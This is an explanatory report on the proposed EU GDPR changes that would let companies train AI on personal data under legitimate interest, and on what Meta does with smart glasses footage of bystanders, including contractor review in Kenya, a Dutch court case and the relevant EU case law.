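# EU privacy reform and the use of Meta smart glasses footage to train AI

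## What is the dispute about, and how does EU data law work?

The European Union is revising the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, and part of the revision concerns training artificial intelligence (AI). In an analysis for Tech Policy Press, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (2 December 2026), Joana Soares reported that the changes could make it easier for Meta and other technology companies to train AI on recordings from smart glasses. Soares named two changes that the EU's member states support. One would state in the GDPR that a company may train AI on people's data because it has a "legitimate interest" in doing so, which means it would not need their consent. The other removes an unconditional right to object to such training.

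The EU has adopted neither. The governments of the member states, acting together in the Council of the EU, have agreed on their negotiating position. The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own, and the two must then approve the same text. Until they do, the current GDPR applies unchanged.

The second change concerns an unconditional right to object to AI training, which the GDPR does not currently provide. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed this right in November 2025 alongside the rule on legitimate interest, as lawyers at the firm Covington explained on their blog, Inside Privacy. The Council removed it and referred instead to the existing right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR, which sometimes allows a company to continue despite an objection. Soares explains this later in the article, but someone who reads only the summary could easily conclude that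 the reform abolishes an existing right.

Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, told Soares that under the Council's text people would have to justify their objections while companies could go on using the data. That fairly describes both the Council's text and current law. In October, noyb had itself pointed out in *AI* (2026) that Article 21 would apply with or without the new reference to it. Compared with current law, the Council's text gives companies a clearer permission and does not give people a new way to refuse. People lose something only in comparison with the Commission's proposal.

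Both changes concern personal data of every kind, including old social media posts and conversations with chatbots. Smart glasses make the problem worse because the people they record are often not customers of the company and may not know that anyone is filming. Meta's glasses have a small white light that blinks when they take a photo or video. A study by HateAid, a German organisation that works against digital violence, found that 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal, and that 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid has filed a criminal complaint over the glasses, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Sardeli's argument does not depend on them, because people can use a right to object only if they know there is something to object to.

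### Camera glasses and the training of AI

Smart glasses look much like ordinary glasses or sunglasses but contain a camera, microphones, speakers and computing parts that can connect to a phone or the internet. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national data protection authorities agree common positions, described their uses in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). People use them to take photos and videos, make calls, listen to music, translate speech and stream live. Some models display information to the wearer, and some help people with disabilities by describing the surroundings aloud or warning of hazards.

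Many smart glasses also have an AI assistant. A wearer who cannot read a menu might look at it and ask aloud what the dishes are. The camera takes a picture, which the glasses typically send through the phone to the provider's computers. An AI model there analyses it, and the wearer hears the answer. Anyone standing behind the menu is in the picture too. The EDPB singled out this situation, in which a provider analyses an image of other people to answer the wearer's question. It also warned that advanced microphones can record background conversations that don't involve the wearer.

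Training an AI model differs from using it to answer a question. A model is a very large set of numbers. To train it, developers repeatedly give it examples, measure how far its output is from the one they want, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. For images, an example may be a photograph with a caption, from which the model learns which patterns of pixels go with which words. Video also shows the order of events, so a model can learn how a hand opens a jar or how a pedestrian crosses a road. For sound, developers often pair a recording with its transcript. Footage from glasses is well suited to training because it shows the world from the same viewpoint that the assistant will later have to interpret.

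Before a model is trained on pictures, a copy of each one goes into a dataset, where employees or contractors may look at it and label it. The trained model does not store the pictures as files, but models can sometimes reproduce pieces of their training material. Developers have no easy way to remove one person's contribution from a finished model, so objecting after training achieves much less than objecting before it. In September 2026, Meta announced an opt-out from training on the glasses' visual data (Bell, 2026, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*).

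### The GDPR's basic terms

Suppose a man with camera glasses (the wearer) films a friend's birthday in a café, and a woman at the next table (a bystander) is in the shot. Almost every question in the dispute is about what the company behind the glasses may do with the footage of her.

The GDPR covers only *personal data*. Article 4, reproduced in *CHAPTER I* by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), defines this as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The woman's face and voice qualify even if nobody at the company knows her name, as long as someone could reasonably work out who she is. The law would not normally cover a clip of empty tables.

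The main duties fall on the *controller*, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. If Meta chooses to train a model on the birthday clip, Meta is the controller for that training, whatever the man's reason for recording it. The GDPR may not apply to the man himself as long as the clip stays among family and friends. According to the EDPB, this exemption for private life does not cover the companies that supply the glasses or the AI service.

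A controller needs a *legal basis*, one of six grounds in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. Article 5, in the CNPD's *CHAPTER II*, also requires a controller to collect data for specified and explicit purposes, so a legal basis for one use does not automatically cover another. Meta might have a legal basis for analysing the clip to answer the man's question and still need to justify training on the woman's face.

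*Consent* must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person has to express it by a statement or a clear affirmative act. The woman who keeps drinking her coffee because she has not noticed the light has not consented, and the man cannot consent for her by accepting Meta's terms of use. It is nearly impossible in practice for a company to rely on consent to train AI on street scenes, since it would have to find and ask everyone who walked past.

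That leaves *legitimate interest* as the most relevant ground. It doesn't require people's agreement, but the company must have a genuine and lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. The Dutch research organisation TNO notes in *Basic Principles of the GDPR* that people's reasonable expectations count in this weighing. In the café example, Meta would weigh the value of a better assistant against the woman's privacy, and consider whether a guest at breakfast would expect her image to be used for AI training. AI developers already often rely on this ground, although its use for training has been legally contested (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The reform would state in law that this ground can be used for training, but would still require the weighing.

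EU law protects some information more strictly, as *special category data*. Article 9, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lists racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. If the woman wears a hospital wristband or tells her companion how she voted, the clip may contain such data. The company would then need an Article 9 exception, such as explicit consent, because a legitimate interest alone is not enough.

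An ordinary video of a face is not biometric data under Article 4, whose definition requires specific technical processing that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. Running face recognition software on the birthday clip would produce biometric data.

The *right to object* depends on the legal basis. Article 21 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) applies where a controller relies on legitimate interest or a public task. If the controller relies on consent, the person can withdraw that consent instead. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, explains in *The right to object to processing of personal data* that the person contacts the controller and gives grounds relating to their particular situation. The controller must then stop unless it has compelling legitimate reasons to continue or needs the data for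 certain legal claims. The woman in the café might write that she is hiding from a violent former partner, and Meta would then have to stop using her image or show why its own reasons override hers.

The GDPR already gives people a stronger right to object when their data is used for direct marketing. They don't have to give a reason, and the company has to stop as soon as it receives the objection. An unconditional right to object to AI training would have worked in much the same way.

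### How the EU makes a law, and where this one stands

Most EU laws follow the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a text, which the Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, which represents the 27 governments, must both approve. Each examines the text and may amend it, in up to three rounds or "readings", according to the Council of the EU's *ordinary legislative procedure*. The European Parliament explains that the two usually reach a compromise in *trilogues*, which are meetings between negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Each side arrives with a position settled in advance. The Council's position is called its negotiating mandate, and it does not bind companies or give citizens any rights.

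On 19 November 2025 the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package of two proposals that would amend many digital laws. One covers the AI Act, the EU's law on the safety and supervision of AI systems. The other covers data, privacy and cybersecurity, including the changes to the GDPR. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), a guide for the marketing news site PPC Land, describes how far the two proposals have since diverged.

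The AI Act part of the reform shows how a proposal becomes law, which in this case took about eight months. The Council and two parliamentary committees had agreed on their positions by 19 March 2026, as the technology law society SCL reported in *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). Negotiators met on 6 May, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed the compromise a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The Council gave its final approval at the end of June. The regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect on the third day after that, under the rule EUbusiness described in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The negotiators had a reason to hurry, since they had mainly agreed to postpone obligations for high-risk AI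 systems that would otherwise have applied from 2 August.

Statements that "the Digital Omnibus is in force" therefore refer to the AI Act part. The proposed rule on legitimate interest and AI training belongs to the data part, which has not reached trilogue. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026 and that the Parliament was expected to follow in February 2027.

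Much can still change before the legislative process ends, as the history of this provision suggests. In April 2026 a Council draft rejected the Commission's new article on AI training outright, and the Brussels news service Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Six months later the provision was back in the Council's mandate, renumbered from 88c to 88bis.

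## What happens to footage from Meta's glasses, and is it used to train AI now?

Whether Meta trains AI on a recording from its glasses depends mainly on how the recording reaches the company. Meta says it does not train on photos and videos people take for their own albums. It does train on pictures the glasses take to help the AI assistant answer a question, but whether this includes pictures from the EU is disputed. Separate rules apply to voice recordings, and they give wearers more choice in the EU than in the United States.

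### Photos and videos

In the café example, the birthday clip with the woman in the background stays on the glasses until the man imports it into Meta's phone app. According to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*, the app briefly holds a copy and saves the clip to the phone's ordinary photo album, and the clip then disappears from the glasses. Meta (2026) promised in an FAQ that only the wearer can see these photos and videos unless he or she chooses to share them.

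Under its privacy terms for the glasses, Meta collects some information about each recording, including the date and time, whether it is a photo or a video, and technical details about the camera (Meta, 2026). If the wearer has switched on location services, it can also collect the location. These terms are for Iceland, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. They took effect on 5 March 2026, with Meta's Irish subsidiary as the controller.

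The clip itself reaches Meta if the man turns on cloud storage, submits it to the AI assistant or posts it on Facebook or Instagram. Cloud storage is optional, but some features need it, such as telling the glasses to send a photo to a friend. Meta then keeps a copy on its servers for 30 days, according to its *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*. According to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, Meta said it does not train AI on people's photos and videos, whatever their cloud setting.

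Sunglass Hut, a chain owned by Meta's manufacturing partner EssilorLuxottica, gives its shop staff a slightly weaker assurance. Its *Privacy on Meta AI glasses* says that pictures in the phone's gallery, including those taken by voice command, are not used to train AI. For anything the wearer shares with the assistant or a cloud service, staff are to refer customers to that product's policies.

If the man posts the clip on Instagram, it comes under Instagram's rules, including those on training AI with public posts, just as if he had filmed it with a phone. A live stream goes directly through Facebook or Instagram and leaves no copy on the glasses. The woman's image could therefore end up in a training dataset even if Meta keeps its promises about private albums.

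The "Additional Data" privacy setting is easy to misread. It lets wearers choose whether to share information about how they use the device to improve Meta's products. Meta states that this does not include photos and videos, so refusing to share the data does not affect what happens to the woman's picture.

### Pictures sent to the AI assistant

Suppose the man does not film but looks at the cake and asks the assistant what kind it is. The glasses take a picture, and the woman is in it again. This picture never appears in his album, but Meta stores it, and contractors may view and label it to help train the company's AI, as Engadget reported.

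Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) argues that such a picture intrudes less on bystanders than an ordinary photograph, because someone who wants a menu translated doesn't intend to keep or share an image of the restaurant. Meta therefore chose to leave the recording light off for AI features on newer models and to protect people in other ways, such as removing key identifying information. This argument considers only what the wearer intends to do with the picture. The birthday clip may never leave the man's phone, but the picture of the cake goes to Meta, which may keep it and show it to strangers.

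The opt-out Meta announced in September 2026 is a setting called "Store visual data from AI experiences". If wearers switch it off, Meta does not store the pictures, let people review them or train on them, according to The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026). *How to stop Meta training its AI models* (Bell, 2026) also links the setting to whether workers can review the images. The change applies only to future pictures and does not cover some information, including the AI's text descriptions of pictures. If the assistant had described "a woman in a red coat at the next table", Meta could keep that description without the photograph.

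It is unclear whether the setting works the same way in the EU, or how much it would switch off there. In the terms for Iceland, Meta says it uses pictures from questions to the assistant to provide the service, but it does not mention them in its list of ways it improves its products. In the British terms, however, which have been in force since 12 October 2026, Meta (2026) says it may use pictures, videos and transcripts from the assistant to improve its products, "including AI at Meta", and gives legitimate interest as the legal basis. British data law still closely resembles the GDPR, so the British terms are a plausible model for what Meta might want to do in the EU.

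The sentence's absence from the Icelandic terms is weak evidence that Meta does not train on these pictures in Europe. The terms for the glasses only supplement Meta's general privacy policy. The British terms are also seven months newer, so the difference may partly reflect when Meta wrote each version.

According to Sunglass Hut's guidance for staff, by contrast, Meta does use EU users' interactions to train "multimodal" AI, which handles pictures and sound as well as text. The guidance gives the start date as "beginning May 27th, 2026", but the year may be a slip, because Meta started using Europeans' conversations with its assistant for training in late May 2025. Its examples of interactions are the messages people send to AI chats, the questions they ask and the images they have the AI generate. They do not include photographs from the glasses. Meta therefore appears to train on some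 of what Europeans say to its assistant, but the guidance does not settle whether it also trains on what their glasses capture.

### Voice recordings

When the man says "Hey Meta", the glasses record his request and any background sound, which could include the woman's conversation. Meta transcribes the speech so that the assistant can respond. The glasses sometimes also start recording because they mistake another sound for the wake phrase.

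In the United States, Meta stores these recordings and transcripts by default for up to a year and uses them to improve its products. Trained reviewers listen to some recordings with the voice's pitch altered, according to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025). Meta deletes accidental recordings within 90 days of detecting them. Wearers could once opt out of having their recordings stored, as PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice* noted. MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025) reports that Meta removed that option in spring 2025 and told customers by email that they would have to delete recordings themselves.

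Wearers in the EU can still refuse, which Engadget attributed to the EU's stricter privacy laws. Under the Icelandic terms, wearers choose whether Meta may store their voice recordings to improve its products, and the assistant works either way. If they agree, software and human reviewers may process the recordings, and Meta may pass them to outside companies. British wearers have the same choice about recordings, but Meta says it will use the transcripts to improve its AI regardless.

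Although European wearers have a choice, Meta does not name consent as its legal basis for improving its voice services. In its terms for Iceland, it relies on legitimate interest, "in accordance with your choice". Meta therefore already uses the same legal basis for audio that the reform would confirm for AI training. Only the wearer has this choice, so if the wearer agrees to storage, someone at the next table has no setting to exclude their own voice.

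### The reviewers in Kenya

The best public evidence of what happens to the footage after it reaches Meta comes from people who have watched it. In late February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation by Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom. The reporters interviewed more than 30 employees of Sama, a Kenyan company that labelled data for Meta, though some had worked on projects unrelated to the glasses. They also spoke to current and former Meta employees, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*.

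Workers described clips of people in the bathroom, having sex or undressing. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* reported that others had seen bank details and that the material included sound as well as pictures. Fortune (2026) quoted one worker who doubted that the people in the videos were aware of the camera: "if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

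According to Pixel Envy's *Annotators in Kenya Describe How They Review Sensitive Data*, the clips seemed to come from Western homes and from people wearing the glasses in their daily lives. The footage thus showed wearers and the people around them, some of whom had probably never accepted Meta's terms. However, "Western" could mean European or American, so the workers' accounts do not establish that Meta sent them recordings from the EU.

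It is also uncertain how these clips got to Kenya. Fortune attributed them to users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. By Engadget's account, asking the assistant about something in view was enough for a contractor to see the picture, which involves much less of a decision than opting in. If Meta is right that private albums stay private, the clips must have come through the assistant or some other form of sharing. A wearer could easily not realise that an assistant session was still running.

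Meta told the BBC that contractors sometimes review what users share with the assistant, and that it first filters the material, for instance by blurring faces. Sources in the investigation said the filters sometimes failed and left people identifiable, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*. A federal lawsuit over the practice followed in the United States.

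Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Meta's spokesperson later told Engadget that the company still sometimes used contractors for human review.

### What Meta denied in Amsterdam

The use of European footage came before an Amsterdam court on 26 November 2026. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming* that the consumer association Consumentenbond and the foundations Offlimits and The Firewall had asked the court to stop sales of the glasses and bar Meta from training AI on the recordings.

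Press accounts differ on what Meta denied. According to IT之家's *因隐私问题，荷兰多个组织要求法院叫停Meta智能眼镜销售* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, a lawyer for the Consumentenbond alleged that Meta processes footage from the glasses in Europe and unlawfully trains AI on it, and Meta's lawyer Bastiaan Kemp denied this. Kelemen's *Hollandiában betiltatnák a Meta okosszemüvegeit* (2026), which also draws on Reuters, describes only a denial that Meta *unlawfully* trains on images from Europe. Meta could truthfully make that narrower denial while training on the images if it considers the training lawful.

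Meta's lawyers told the same court that the glasses cover faces before sending a picture to the servers of Meta's Irish subsidiary. When the judge asked how this worked, they said that the glasses place a grey oval over each face, according to The Firewall's *Meta-bril herkent gezichten, ondanks wat Meta de rechter vertelt*. Pictures from European wearers therefore do reach Meta, so the company can hardly have meant that it processes no European footage. The dispute is about what the pictures show and what Meta does with them.

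The Firewall tested the claim about faces. Its reporters looked at photographs of well-known people through the glasses and asked the assistant who they were. It named several, including Donald Trump, the Dutch politician Mark Rutte and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The reporters then covered the faces in photographs with grey ovals and gave these to Meta's AI, which could no longer name anyone. They concluded that the glasses had not hidden the faces in the first test.

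The second step makes the test fairly persuasive because it suggests that the AI was not guessing from clothing or background. But The Firewall is a party to the case, and it tested printed or displayed photographs of famous people. Software that looks for living faces in a room might miss a face in a photograph, so the test does not show how often Meta's masking fails on a bystander in a café. According to The Firewall, Meta gave the court no technical evidence that the masking works.

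Some of the campaigners' claims go beyond the evidence. On the morning of the hearing, The Firewall's *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta* accused Meta of sucking images and sound straight into its cloud. That is true of questions to the assistant, but it conflicts with Meta's description of how it handles ordinary photos and videos, and the Kenyan workers' testimony does not disprove that description. The article's complaint that Meta does not explain exactly how it trains on what it collects is better supported.

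People outside Meta can test whether the glasses' assistant recognises a face, but they cannot see whether Meta then deletes the picture, sends it to a contractor or adds it to a training dataset. Nor can they check whether Meta separates European pictures from American ones before training. Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, told Soares that it is currently very hard to prove that a company has trained AI on a particular person's data. *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026) reported that even US senators were still asking Meta in November 2026 whether pictures of strangers went into its training data.

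### Why first-person video is useful

Most online video shows people from the outside, and it is often edited and shot from a fixed camera. Smart glasses keep the wearer's hands in view and turn towards whatever he or she needs next. They also record the dull and awkward moments that people seldom upload, such as searching a drawer for the right lid.

For *Ego4D* (2022), Kristen Grauman and colleagues at Meta and a group of universities collected about 3,670 hours of everyday video from cameras worn by 931 people in nine countries. They used it to set tasks for AI models, such as finding where the wearer had last put an object or predicting what the wearer would do next. An assistant in a pair of glasses has to do similar things. The participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers removed identifying details where necessary.

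First-person video can also help to train robots. In *EgoMimic* (2024), Simar Kareer and colleagues used Meta's Aria research glasses to record people doing manual tasks, then trained a robot on these recordings and on demonstrations with the robot itself. An extra hour of human recordings improved the results considerably more than an extra hour of robot demonstrations. Human recordings are also easier to make because they don't require a robot.

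Customers' pictures have another advantage over research footage, because each one comes with a real question. A developer can see what people want to know, check whether the assistant answered correctly and have a contractor supply a better answer. Where the pictures are taken also matters, because an assistant trained mainly on American streets may well struggle to read a Polish parking sign. Sunglass Hut tells its staff to expect a better product if the AI is trained on information that reflects the languages, geography and cultural references of people in the EU.

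Meta also has far more potential contributors than any research project. Together with EssilorLuxottica, it sold more than 7 million pairs of smart glasses worldwide in 2025, about 80% of the market, according to IT之家's summary of Reuters. We can't tell from these sales how many owners use the assistant or how many pictures Meta keeps. But if only one buyer in a thousand let Meta train on their pictures, that would be about 7,000 people, more than seven times as many as took part in Ego4D.

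Future glasses could collect much more. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta has been testing prototypes that record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that wearers can later ask about things they saw or heard. According to SiliconANGLE, Meta would extract information for the AI to search but would not store the raw recordings, and people within the company disagree about whether to train AI on what this feature collects.

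## Who is legally responsible for a bystander's image, the wearer or Meta?

Both the wearer and Meta can be responsible, but for different things. In the café example, the man with the glasses has no duties under the GDPR as long as he keeps the birthday clip within his private life. If he posts it publicly, he becomes responsible for filming the woman and publishing the footage. Meta cannot use the exemption for private life, so it must comply with the GDPR in whatever it decides to do with her picture, including training AI on it.

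### When the GDPR exempts the wearer

Under Article 2, the GDPR does not apply to what people do with data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this household exemption, anyone with a holiday album would need a legal basis for keeping it. The exemption predates the GDPR, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, set the exemption's limits in three cases that the EDPB cites in its 13 October 2026 statement on smart glasses.

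In the first case, Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, made a website about herself and her parish colleagues, which mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time. She meant no harm and made no money from it, but in 2003 the Court held that the exemption did not cover her because anyone on the internet could read the page.

The Court reasoned the same way in 2019 about Sergejs Buivids, a Latvian who filmed police officers while they took his statement and put the video on YouTube. It added that filming and posting the video might count as journalism, for which EU law allows exceptions, and left the Latvian court to decide. A wearer who posts a video of police misconduct may therefore have a defence that does not cover posting a video of a stranger eating breakfast.

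František Ryneš fixed a camera under the roof of his family's house in the Czech Republic after strangers had repeatedly broken its windows. The camera also recorded the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. He did not publish the recordings but gave them to the police, who identified two suspects, and one of them questioned whether the camera was legal. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the household exemption must be read narrowly and does not cover video surveillance that takes in even part of a public space. The ruling meant that Ryneš had to comply with data protection law, not that his camera was illegal. The Court noted that protecting his home and family could count as a legitimate interest.

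The third case, Ryneš, is the most awkward one for smart glasses. Read literally, it could cover every tourist who films a street, but the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video devices treat a tourist as exempt if he shows his holiday footage only to friends and family. The difference seems to be that Ryneš's camera ran continuously to watch a place, while a tourist films selected moments. A man filming a birthday is like the tourist, but someone who keeps the glasses recording on the way to work, in case there is an argument, is closer to Ryneš.

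Some people use the glasses to collect evidence, according to *The connected gaze* (Bruna, 2026), a sociological study that the EDPB commissioned and published with its statement. Bruna interviewed 22 people between March and August 2026 and found that the glasses were becoming a tool for watching others and gathering proof in everyday life. Only seven of the 22 used smart glasses, and most of the seven came from online groups for enthusiasts, so the study cannot show how common this is.

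For ordinary clips, responsibility depends mainly on who gets to see them. If the man sends the birthday clip to one friend, the EDPB considers him exempt. If he posts it on a public social media account, where anyone can see it, he becomes a controller, possibly jointly with others, and has to meet all of a controller's obligations, including telling the woman at the next table what he is doing with her image. Many cases fall between these two, such as a private account with 600 approved followers.

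The EDPB's press release is a little misleading about the exemption. It says the exemption covers a user who "records a video of family members or friends", which suggests that it depends on who is in the picture. The example in the statement itself depends on who receives the picture, which fits the Lindqvist and Buivids cases better.

Many wearers probably lose the exemption without realising it. The younger people Bruna interviewed particularly valued the glasses for making immersive videos for Instagram and TikTok. One example in the study was a video of someone stacking shelves in a hypermarket. If the person filming posts it publicly and a customer is recognisable in it, the person filming takes on a controller's duties towards that customer.

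A wearer who is exempt from the GDPR may still break other laws. The EDPB mentions criminal, civil and labour law, and some places, such as changing rooms and medical facilities, may have their own bans on recording.

### Why the exemption does not cover Meta

The household exemption does not cover a company that receives the data. The EDPB bases this on the GDPR's introductory recitals, which state that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for private activity. Even if the man's question to the assistant about the cake is purely personal, Meta's analysis of the picture is fully subject to the GDPR.

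According to the EDPB, a provider that analyses a bystander's image may be a controller, either alone or jointly. A company that only follows someone else's instructions is a *processor*, which has fewer duties. Meta might claim this role when it only stores a clip in the cloud for the wearer. It could not plausibly do so for AI training, since the wearer does not choose the model, the dataset or the contractors who label the images.

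The Court has also divided responsibility between successive uses of the same data. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The Court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same reasoning, if the man posts the birthday clip publicly, he is responsible for filming and posting it, and Meta is responsible for any training it later does on it.

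This division can leave the woman with no one to hold responsible under the GDPR. A company is not the controller of everything its customers film just because it made the camera. If the clip stays on the man's phone and Meta keeps no copy, he is exempt and Meta is probably not a controller for the clip. She would have to rely on other laws, such as national rules on secret filming. The gap matters less for AI training, since Meta needs a copy of the clip to train on it.

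The EDPB also wants wearers to respect other people's privacy, including by telling them about the glasses. However, companies should not rely on wearers to fulfil the companies' own duties. Meta therefore could not satisfy the GDPR by asking its customers to warn everyone nearby. The man can tell the woman that he is filming, but he does not know who at Meta will see the picture or how long the company will keep it.

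### What Meta must tell a bystander

The GDPR requires controllers to tell people how their data is used, and the deadline depends on where the data comes from. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data directly from a person must inform that person at the time. Under Article 14, a controller that gets the data from another source usually has up to a month, and it need not inform people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

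The difference matters to the woman in the café because Meta does not know who she is and cannot contact her. Under Article 14, Meta could argue that informing her is impossible, an exception that Article 13 does not contain. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, accept that this exception may apply to developers who collect training data from websites.

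In December 2025, the CJEU clarified which article applies to body cameras. Stockholm's public transport company, SL, had given its ticket inspectors cameras to deter violence and confirm the identity of passengers they fined. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the cameras recorded sound and pictures in a loop and overwrote them every minute unless someone saved them. The Swedish data protection authority fined SL 16 million kronor (about €1.4 million), a quarter of it for not informing passengers properly. SL argued that Article 13 did not apply because it had collected the data indirectly.

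The Court disagreed. Its press release *GDPR* (2025) explains that observing people counts as collecting data directly from them, even if they do nothing and do not know about it. SL therefore had to inform passengers immediately. It could put the most important information on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to find. The full information includes who the controller is, why it is processing the data, who will receive the data and how long the controller will store it. In a passage that Lewis Silkin quotes, the Court warned that applying Article 14 instead would risk "hidden surveillance practices".

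It is unclear whether the same rule applies to Meta. The formal ruling in *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers only body cameras worn by ticket inspectors on public transport. Terence Cassar of the law firm GTG considers it important for other "observational" recording tools too. The Court's reasoning supports that view. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (Pingen, 2026) explains that the deciding factor was the source of the data, and the woman in the café is the source of her own image, just as the passengers were of theirs.

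But unlike the inspectors, who worked for SL, wearers do not work for Meta. The CJEU describes collection as indirect when the controller has no direct contact with the person and gets the data from another source. Meta could argue that it has never had contact with the woman and got her picture from the man.

That argument is weak for pictures taken for the assistant. The man only asks a question, and Meta's system takes the picture. Treating him as the source would be rather artificial and would result in the hidden collection that worried the Court. Meta has a better argument about a clip that the man films for himself and posts on Instagram a week later, because Meta receives a finished recording from someone else. The comparison with body cameras is therefore fairly convincing for assistant pictures and doubtful for posted clips.

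If Article 13 applies, Meta's present design falls well short of its requirements. On newer models, the recording light is off for AI features, so a bystander may get no signal. Even when the light is on, it doesn't identify Meta or indicate that footage may be used to train AI.

The EDPB doubts that ordinary privacy notices can solve this problem, because the maker has no relationship with passers-by. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026), a blog post that quotes the statement at length, lists the alternatives the EDPB suggests: lights visible in most conditions, a shutter sound, spoken commands, frames that look unlike ordinary glasses, and phone alerts for people who sign up. The glasses should also be unable to record when the indicator is covered. Most of these measures would reveal that someone is recording but not what Meta does with the picture afterwards. A phone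 alert could link to a full explanation, but only for those who signed up.

### Using the picture for a new purpose

Even if Meta may lawfully analyse the picture of the cake to answer the man's question, the GDPR limits its reuse of the picture to train AI. A controller may use data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the person consents, or a specific law allows it. The EDPB reminded makers of smart glasses and providers of linked services of this requirement.

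Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors: how closely the original and new purposes are linked, the context in which the controller collected the data (especially its relationship with the person), how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. A controller has to judge these factors together.

Meta's best argument would be that training improves the same assistant that answered the question. The CJEU accepted a somewhat similar link in *Digi* (2022), in which a Hungarian internet and television provider had copied customers' data into a test database after a technical fault. The Court held that this could be compatible with the original purpose because fixing faults was closely connected to providing the service customers had subscribed to. It also considered what customers could legitimately expect.

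This argument might work for the man's own data, since he chose to use the assistant. It is much weaker for the woman's. She has no contract with Meta and does not know that it has her picture, which might reveal something about her health or show whom she was with. If Meta uses the picture for training, a contractor may look at it, and she cannot easily get its effect removed from the finished model. Reliable face masking would help Meta's case, but whether Meta's masking works is disputed.

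Meta could avoid the compatibility test by making AI training one of its purposes from the start. It might do this with wording like that in its British terms, which mention improving AI among the uses of pictures from the assistant. Meta would still need a legal basis for the training. It would also have to inform the people concerned, and privacy terms that only the wearer sees do not inform bystanders.

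The EDPB's most direct comment on AI training concerns the legal basis. It does not rule out legitimate interest, but in the passage that SmarterArticles quotes, it says the required weighing of interests would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training, given how little bystanders currently learn about the recording. They would not expect such a use, especially if they did not know about the recording. The EDPB applies the same warning to other commercial uses that go beyond the service the wearer asked for. Meta could not fix the problem by asking bystanders for consent after the recording, because that consent would not be valid.

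This does not amount to a ban. Part of the objection is that transparency is poor today, so a company that made its glasses much more noticeable would have a better case. It would still have to show why someone who sees a camera in a café should expect the picture to be used to train an AI model.

The statement is also not binding. Rijo (2026) points out in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* that it is neither formal guidelines nor a decision against any company, and that it does not name Meta or any other manufacturer. The EDPB calls its views preliminary. Still, the national authorities that adopted the statement also enforce the GDPR, so it is a good indication of how they would approach a complaint. Meta could challenge their interpretation in court, and judges would be free to disagree with it.

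## Can a company already train AI on personal data without consent?

A company can already train AI on personal data without consent if the training passes the legitimate interest test. The company has to show that it needs the data and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Meta relied on this test when it began training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in May 2025. A German court refused to stop the training, but the court ruled in an urgent procedure and left the hardest question for later. Training on smart glasses pictures of bystanders would be harder to justify, mainly because nobody has made those pictures public and the bystanders do not know that Meta has them.

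### The three steps of the test

Under the CJEU's case law, a controller must meet three separate conditions: legitimate interest, necessity and balancing. The EDPB (2024) explained in Opinion 28/2024 how regulators should apply these conditions to AI models.

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. Most AI developers can meet these conditions. The EDPB gives the example of developing a conversational agent to assist users, so an assistant for smart glasses would very probably qualify. A company that stored street scenes in case they became useful one day would have more trouble meeting them.

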